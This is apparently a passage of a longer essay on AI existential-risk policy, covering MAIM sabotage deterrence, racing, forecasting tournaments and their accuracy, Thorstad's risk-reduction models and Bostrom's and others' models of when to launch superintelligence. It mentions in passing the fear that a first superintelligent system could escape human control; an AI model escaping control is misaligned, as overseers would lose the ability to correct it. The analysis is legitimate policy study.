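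In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close, by hacking its training runs or, if that failed, bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat alone will deter states from trying, so that no attacks are needed. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they propose that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

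Critics doubt that AI sabotage would work like nuclear deterrence. A country that suffers a nuclear attack knows it has been attacked and can retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, based on what its spies thought a rival was about to achieve. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could easily misjudge this, and either miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence and the assumption that a state could reliably disable a rival's programme.

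Large, fast shifts in power, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues predict, make war likely in Fearon's and Powell's models. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and finds a significant risk of war before any state gets superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that states will be tempted to strike first whether or not anyone writes a doctrine about it, and that clear warnings are better than surprise attacks. That is a good argument for openness about data centres but a weaker one for relying on sabotage, because the target might hide its next project or retaliate.

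### Racing to be safe

A state that fears a rival's technology can try to develop it first instead of attacking. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that the German effort was far behind, but the American project continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds.

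Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should build superintelligence before China. He thought a comfortable lead would allow it to slow down at the most dangerous moment and make the technology safe. This could work if the lead were large and the leader did slow down. But the Chinese government would have no reason to trust that a superintelligent America would leave it alone, so it would try to catch up. The American lead would then shrink, leaving less time to make the technology safe.

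In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that hostility between teams and a larger number of teams can both increase the danger. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows the race is close will take fewer precautions. If this is right, opening data centres to rivals might make a sabotage regime more stable but also make the rivals more reckless.

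### Security with rivals

These cases count against one state's attempt to make itself safe at the expense of others. Defenders of existential security can reply that they want safety for humanity as a whole. In 1982 an independent commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme made this argument about nuclear weapons in its report *Common Security*. Its members, who included former US secretary of state Cyrus Vance and Soviet adviser Georgi Arbatov, argued that neither side could become safe by frightening the other, because both would perish in a nuclear war. They proposed steps such as removing short-range nuclear weapons from a strip of central Europe.

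In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) borrows a distinction between "security against" an enemy, which nuclear deterrence and alliances such as NATO provide, and "security with" potential enemies. He thinks existential security has to be the second kind because it aims to protect humanity rather than any one state. To illustrate the danger of "security against", he cites a set of 15 war games about a conflict over Taiwan, three of which ended in large nuclear exchanges with hundreds of millions of casualties.

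Lewis-Jones argues that governments keep relying on weapons that could destroy them because nuclear weapons have become part of how these states see themselves, so disarmament feels like a loss of identity. This may explain some of their reluctance, but a government with no attachment to its weapons would still have reason to keep them if it thought its rival might cheat. Lewis-Jones hopes that liberal states will come to see nuclear threats as contrary to their values. He accepts that existential security will fail unless states come to see it as part of their national security.

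The reply succeeds as a defence of the goal. A lower risk of nuclear war makes Americans, Russians and Chinese safer at the same time, without requiring any of them to become helpless. But the reply does not show that states can move from one kind of security to the other without leaving someone exposed for a time. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, which it did not have the codes to launch, in return for a promise in 1994 that Russia and others would respect its borders. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea has cited Libya as a reason to keep its own nuclear weapons.

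Other steps have gone much better. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts within days. The two countries removed thousands of weapons from service without waiting for a treaty. Neither had to trust the other much, because each kept enough long-range missiles to retaliate. Eliminating the last weapons would be harder because, as Craig feared, a country could hide a few bombs and defy others that had none.

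The preventive-war model also implies ways to make a shift in power safer. If power shifts slowly, a declining state enjoys more of the benefits of peace while it is still strong, and has less reason to fight. Fearon adds that a rising state may gain by limiting how much stronger it becomes if this prevents an attack. In 19th-century Europe, for example, states that won territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too. A leading AI power could similarly share the benefits of its systems or accept a cap on its largest training runs.

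A cap on both the United States and China might disturb the balance between them less than a race that one could win outright. But each would need to inspect the other's data centres, and whichever was ahead would have to give up an advantage it hoped to keep. They might also want to threaten force against anyone who broke the agreement. Iran has refused to discuss inspections under such a threat, and a nuclear-armed state would be in a much stronger position to refuse.

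## How much weight estimates of existential risk can bear

Whether governments should cap AI training runs, or bomb a data centre that breaks the cap, depends heavily on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Published estimates of that chance differ more than a hundredfold. Most are opinions rather than measurements, so it matters how people arrived at them and whether their other predictions came true.

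### Ord's guesses and the 2022 tournament

Ord's figure of one in six combines separate guesses about each danger. He gave AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural disasters together 1 in 10,000. Only the last estimate can draw on a long record, because humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* cites two earlier estimates that were also high. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100, and at a 2008 conference in Oxford the median estimate for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%.

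In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, made a more systematic attempt with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes the design. Over four months, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead, made forecasts, explained them and tried to change each other's minds. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the institute rewarded people for guessing what other participants would forecast. These were the median answers:

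| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (over 10% of people die within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The forecasters also disagreed with Ord about which dangers are worst. Superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while Ord thought engineered pandemics over 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

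According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. This was true even of the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. In comments on the announcement, some participants gave more practical reasons for the continued disagreement. They had to argue in writing, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply.

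The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup and 51% dropped out of the tournament, compared with 9% and 19% of the superforecasters. The wording of the questions may have mattered too. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, but its size is unknown.

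Before the tournament, two of its organizers and a co-author conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock 2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing estimates that governments could act on, because the stakes are extreme and feedback comes slowly.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172. Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate all technological progress. Over all 38 questions, the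 two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than a simple forecast of no change.

The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. The results therefore give no reason to trust either the pessimists or the optimists more. The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030.

Newer forecasts come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry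 a $1 million prize. They gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Their estimates for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less. Some forecasters gave low figures partly because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after a solution is published, so the forecasts don't reflect only their views of AI's abilities.

Forecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100, most likely around 2047. The two surveys defined AGI differently, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 survey also asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability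 by the end of the year. The median expert predicted tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found in May and June that most forecasters think AI's danger is connected to its progress, although underestimating its progress does not necessarily mean underestimating its danger. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. AI has advanced so fast in 2026 that the slow scenario now looks unlikely, so by the experts' own reasoning, their overall estimate should be well above 2%. However, the 10% figure is still an opinion, and AI's success at solving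 mathematical problems does not show that it will kill anyone.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such estimates. They write that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain how it was reached, and they think nobody can do this for the probability that AI will cause extinction.

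Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as substitutes, but neither shows whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from theory instead. They have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them estimate how often large ones happen and how much dust they would throw up. The risk from AI depends on inventions and political decisions, and nobody has a comparable theory of those. Estimates of it therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

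We can learn little from a forecaster's record about how well they judge rare events, though that record is often why we trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Showing reliably that the first was better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. The overestimate rarely hurts the second forecaster's score much, because 1% and one in a million score almost equally well when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty under the first rule if it happens, so someone who is unsure has a reason to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already worry about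 AI are more likely to take up AI safety research or forecasting.

They are right that track records cannot settle the matter, and the institute's later scoring supports them. But the scoring also weakens their suggestion that anyone who must rely on these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the experts', because the superforecasters were no more accurate overall and did worse on AI.

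A reader of their essay raised another problem, about what these estimates assume people will do. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it. A risk estimate that assumed they would succeed might be close to zero, but this would be a poor reason to cancel the deflection programme. Forecasts of AI risk seldom make clear how much caution they assume. Ord's figures assume that humanity will make some response to the dangers, so they understate the risk of doing nothing.

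### Why higher risk does not make prevention astronomically valuable

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the estimates. Thorstad accepts a high estimate for the sake of argument, then asks what follows. He uses a simple model that he credits to Ord. Suppose each century of human life has value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity gets the value of this century only if it survives it, which has probability 1 − *r*, and the value of the next with probability (1 − *r*)^2, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is

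*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)^2 + *v*(1 − *r*)^3 + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4*v*. Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the rest, which comes to *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, whatever the value of *r*. For a cut of one tenth:

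| Risk per century | Size of the cut | Value of surviving this century | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 50*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.02 points | 500*v* | 0.1*v* |

When risk is high, cutting it by a tenth prevents more deaths this century but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out. A fixed cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less when risk is higher. It is worth 0.05*v* at a risk of 20%, compared with 0.5*v* at 2%.

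Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If each century is worth more than the last, in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the cut of one tenth at 20% risk is worth 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of that number, it is worth 4.5*v*. Neither is astronomical. The result changes much more if risk falls sharply after a dangerous period, as the time of perils hypothesis says. This is what the same cut is worth if risk stays at 20% for a number of centuries and then drops for good:

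| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

So pessimists who claim astronomical value for prevention need the danger to end soon and almost completely. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons to expect this are weak. Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord thinks natural disasters are a tiny part of the risk, and colonists could carry a pathogen to Mars. Greater international unity would help, but far less than pessimists need. India and China each contain about 17% of the world's people, so caring about all of humanity instead of only their own citizens would multiply their reasons for caution by about six. For the United States, with about 4%, the figure would be about 25. In his paper, he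 sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by helping a single authority to control every other risk.

Even on the simple model, prevention can be very valuable. Cutting a 20% risk of extinction by two percentage points would save an expected 160 million of the eight billion people now alive. Thorstad accepts that the benefits to living people alone may justify the cost of some measures, so his result does not undermine Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more.

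In the model, at 20% risk per century, removing 90% of this century's risk is worth 0.9*v*, while removing 90% of the risk in every century is worth 45*v*. By this calculation alone, a safeguard that lasted forever would be worth 50 times as much as one that lasted a century. This is awkward for critics of permanent institutions, because it would be a strong reason to make the safeguard permanent unless a permanent institution might also do permanent harm.

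### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad's critics mostly attack the assumption of constant risk. One reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of the argument, thought a larger civilization should be harder to destroy, because every settlement would have to perish. The reader admitted that a larger population could be in more danger if any one member could destroy everyone. Thorstad doubted that population growth alone would change his conclusions much, and wanted somebody to model how resources reduce risk.

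*Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that some dangers may arise only once. Nuclear war can break out in any year that countries have the weapons, but the invention of superintelligence might be a single event that humanity either survives or does not. Uncertainty about the rate of risk also matters. At the Stern Review's rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high, and at 0.01% a year the chance is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%. In the long run, nearly all the value comes from the possibility that risk is low.

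This possibility can make a large difference even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that risk will almost vanish after this century and that humanity will last ten million centuries, Bostrom's conservative estimate. Cutting this century's risk by two percentage points would then be worth about 10,000*v*. Thorstad concedes that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils makes prevention astronomically valuable. He replies that critics of longtermism do not need a single decisive objection, since several doubts can each lower the estimated value by orders of magnitude.

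That is reasonable, but a 5% chance that risk will fall and stay low for millions of years still leaves a very large expected value, while a one-in-a-million chance brings back the problem of fanaticism. The dispute therefore depends on how likely that outcome is, which is even harder to estimate than the risk in this century.

### Holding critics to the same standard

Weak evidence for a high estimate of existential risk does not show that the risk is low, though Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes write as if it did. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but leave the argument for a later essay. One of their readers replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and that anyone who cannot estimate the risk cannot be confident about how restrictions would affect it.

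Narayanan and Kapoor answer a related objection in a footnote. They argue that people who want to restrict freedom should have to justify their estimates, so possible exaggeration deserves more scrutiny than possible understatement. This is a good rule for a government that wants to search homes or ban research. But a company that builds a system many experts consider dangerous should also have to justify its confidence that the system is safe.

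Estimates of totalitarian risk fail the same tests. Caplan's 5% chance of a lasting totalitarian world government has no reference class, and nobody can score a forecast about the next thousand years. In its 2026 survey on major risks, the institute asked experts an easier question. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two today. Many democracies have failed before, so forecasters have a record to work from, and they will learn the answer. But they will learn little from it about whether a world dictatorship could last forever.

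Critics have better evidence when they discuss the ordinary harms of coercion. Historians have documented what the Stasi did to East Germans and what the FBI did to Martin Luther King Jr., and governments can expect similar abuses if they give security services similar powers. Someone who dismisses extinction from AI as speculation can consistently cite this history, but not the guess that a world state would become a permanent tyranny, because that is speculation too.

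### Which policies depend on the exact number

In the Forethought example, a strong world government removes the risk of extinction but makes the future 5% worse, so the trade is worth making only if the risk is above 5%. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1% and its experts put it at 6%. A government that trusted the superforecasters would refuse the trade, and one that trusted the experts would narrowly accept it. With estimates this uncertain, neither could be confident that it had chosen correctly, and a mistake might be impossible to reverse.

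Shulman and Thornley's package of vaccines, monitoring and safety research is much less sensitive to the risk estimate. On their cautious assumptions, it breaks even if it removes about 3% of the risk of catastrophe over a decade. If the risk were a tenth of what they assume, the package would have to remove about a third of it to break even, which is much harder but perhaps possible. Some measures would be useful even if existential risk were negligible. Safer laboratories, for example, prevent ordinary accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor support policies of this kind, including many that help societies recover from disasters. The reader who challenged them made the fair point that policies should also be adequate if the risk turns out to be high.

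A cap on AI training falls somewhere between these cases. It could lead to large losses in medicine and economic growth, so its value depends on the risk estimate. But if governments could easily lift the cap, imposing it by mistake would do much less harm than mistakenly creating a world state, and they could learn more while it was in force.

Better evidence may not bring the two sides together quickly. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* estimates that answering one of the best short-term questions they found would narrow this gap of about 20 percentage points by only one. The groups were much closer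 on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. They seem to disagree largely about how soon AI could do serious harm.

Another useful approach is to ask forecasters what a result would mean before it is known, which makes it harder for them to explain the result away later. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a small pilot survey of this kind, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow from several hypothetical findings about AI's ability to speed up AI research.

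Governments' reactions to smaller disasters would also be evidence about existential risk. High estimates would look less plausible if governments fixed the causes of early incidents, and low estimates would look less plausible if governments ignored those incidents. The median expert in the 2026 survey sees a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Forecasters disagreed about whether such events would lead governments to act before a much larger catastrophe.

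## Whether slower technology lowers total risk

If governments did act, they might slow a dangerous technology. This would give researchers more time to make it safe, but would also expose people to existing dangers for longer and postpone the technology's benefits. Bostrom has argued for great patience in one paper and for haste in another because he considered different people's interests in each.

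### Ten million years or a few months

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how much value humanity loses each year it delays settling space. The loss is huge if every possible future person counts, but he argued that safety still matters far more than speed. Galaxies will last for billions of years, and starting ten million years late would shorten a billion-year future by only 1%. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over ten million years.

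This comparison assumes that people are safe while they wait. Even at a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would almost certainly not survive such a long wait. Bostrom's figure shows that lost time alone matters little to someone who values all future people equally, but it doesn't show that a very long wait would be wise.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and without a great advance in medicine nearly all the rest will die within a century. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. In his simplest case, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance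 *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97%.

The limit is this high because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

### When to stop waiting

People can also launch superintelligence later, once it is safer. In Bostrom's fuller model, safety work cuts the risk by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to wait is

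*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it (0.105 for a cut of 10% a year). The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ and *m*₁, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

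| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, waits are longest when safety work moves at a moderate speed, because fast work makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow work often makes it pointless. The model also implies that people should launch while the risk is still high. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should launch once it has fallen to about 19%.

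Other assumptions change the wait by a few years. If a launch today carries a 50% risk and that risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the wait rises to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries they might gain count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Even if life became infinitely better, the wait would be 3.6 years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Bostrom also finds that people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once should wait somewhat longer.

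He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he warns that a pause could backfire. Research might move into secret or military programmes, and chips and algorithms might keep improving, causing AI to leap ahead when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

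### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but including them makes the best wait much longer. Suppose the aim is to bring humanity safely through the arrival of superintelligence, other existential risks total 0.1% a year, and superintelligence would end those other risks. In the example with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait is then about 38 years instead of 9.4, and people should launch only when the risk is below 1%.

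Bostrom may also overstate how much waiting would harm people alive today. He assumes that 1/40 of them, or 2.5%, die each year. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, points out that about 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, which is only 0.75%. At that rate, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 20 years. The right wait for people now alive is probably between 9 and 20 years, because their death rate would rise as they aged during a long delay.

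In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people also care about generations not yet born. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

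Bostrom says openly that he is examining only one moral viewpoint, which is normal in philosophy. But his comparison with surgery strengthens the objection about consent, because a patient chooses for herself whether to have an operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. People's interests would also conflict since, as Bostrom notes, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, who can more easily wait.

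Average life expectancy is also an odd measure of what is good for everyone alive. Bostrom says the risk in his model could instead stand for the share of the population expected to die. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give 1,400 years each to the other 3% would then come out slightly ahead, with an average of 42 years per person (0.03 × 1,400), though hardly anyone would think it worth doing.

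### Could faster growth make humanity safer?

Bostrom's models concern one technology. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider technological progress as a whole and argue that speeding it up usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens.

Their argument begins with "state risk," the danger of living with technology that already exists, such as nuclear weapons. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage in which the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year. The total risk is about 18% if the stage takes 100 years, but about 10% if it takes 50. Stopping at that stage would eventually be fatal. Going back would not help much either. If a disaster returned the world to the technology of 1924, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

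Faster progress helps only if a safer stage lies ahead, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect one. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so they give up a growing share of what they could consume for safety. Risk rises at first, as dangerous inventions arrive, and later falls. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed a similar path as countries developed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy may be a sign of this shift toward safety. The argument gives the time of perils hypothesis some of the support that Thorstad found missing.

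In one simulation, the economy could grow by 2% a year, and existential risk is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity then has a 65% chance of surviving for good. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's preferred assumption is that their package of targeted measures would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points over a decade, so this much narrower effort might achieve nearly as much as the ten-year jump.

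### When faster growth does not help

The result depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by half or less, they never spend enough on safety, and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. The result also requires that people can reduce risk without becoming poorer than they were before.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments make the best trade-off between consumption and safety, even if they care little about the distant future, but real governments may not do so. In one of the paper's examples, speeding up dangerous technology while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable reduces a positive chance of survival to zero. This could happen with AI if safety research could not keep up with faster progress. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that the curve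 can fail if countries do not coordinate or if an AI system's values become fixed too early.

Some dangers come from creating a technology rather than from living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. Bostrom's urn is an example, since each new invention is a ball that might be black. If each invention is equally dangerous however fast people work, speeding up brings the danger forward without changing the total. If rushing makes each invention more dangerous, speeding up raises the total. Permanently stopping the development of new technology avoids further transition risk.

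In the model, good policy can make faster progress safer even for transition risk, partly because one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, but not for protective equipment, which each laboratory has to have for itself.

Superintelligence would be mostly a transition risk, because the main fear is that the first such system will escape control. The model therefore gives little reason to race to build it, even if faster progress in general makes people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner, which is nearly the opposite of what Andreessen wants.

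In the abstract of a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between wealth and safety.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles I. Jones asks how much risk people should accept for the wealth that AI could bring. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says the risk figure is made up. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000, about six times the $40,000 an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. In the model, they should stop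 using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% chance of death then equals the gain from 10% growth.

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and people should stop using the AI after 40 years, when they would be 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling instead cut the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If it cut the value to an eighth, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2%. If the AI had a 2% chance a year of killing everyone, they should not use it at all, even with logarithmic utility.

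Jones's second model has a single risk at the start, followed by permanently faster growth. He also considers an extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite at once. These are the highest risks of extinction worth accepting:

| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and life expectancy doubled to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
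| A quarter | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| An eighth | 2% | 3% | 27% |

In the last two rows, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because wealth can improve a person's life only so much. Longer lives are worth a much larger risk. Someone who might live to 200 instead of 100 could reasonably accept a greater chance of dying now.

In Jones's model, the effect of caring more about the future depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If it does not, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy so much. If it does, the acceptable risk rises, to above 90% in one example, because an enormous number of later people would also live longer. The second result assumes that lives will never lengthen without AI. If ordinary medicine could lengthen them as much a century later, refusing the risk would mean losing only a century of longer lives. Jones accepts that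 waiting may be best if safety work can lower the risk.

Jones's results and those of Trammell and Aschenbrenner together pose a problem for anyone who wants to accelerate everything. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth makes humanity safer only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer. But Jones finds that if it does, the wealth AI could bring is worth only a small risk of extinction. The case for taking a large risk would then depend mainly on AI helping people live longer.

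### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI down if they find that safety requires it, which he calls "building the brakes". He agrees with Bostrom that delay does harm but thinks the harm is fairly small. He counts the 0.75% of people who die each year and an existential risk of about 0.1% a year from sources other than AI. To be worthwhile, each further year of delay must then lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much future people count. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. Because waiting has dangers too, he also criticizes supporters of a pause who would impose one for a risk of 1% or less, or keep it until someone proved AI safe.

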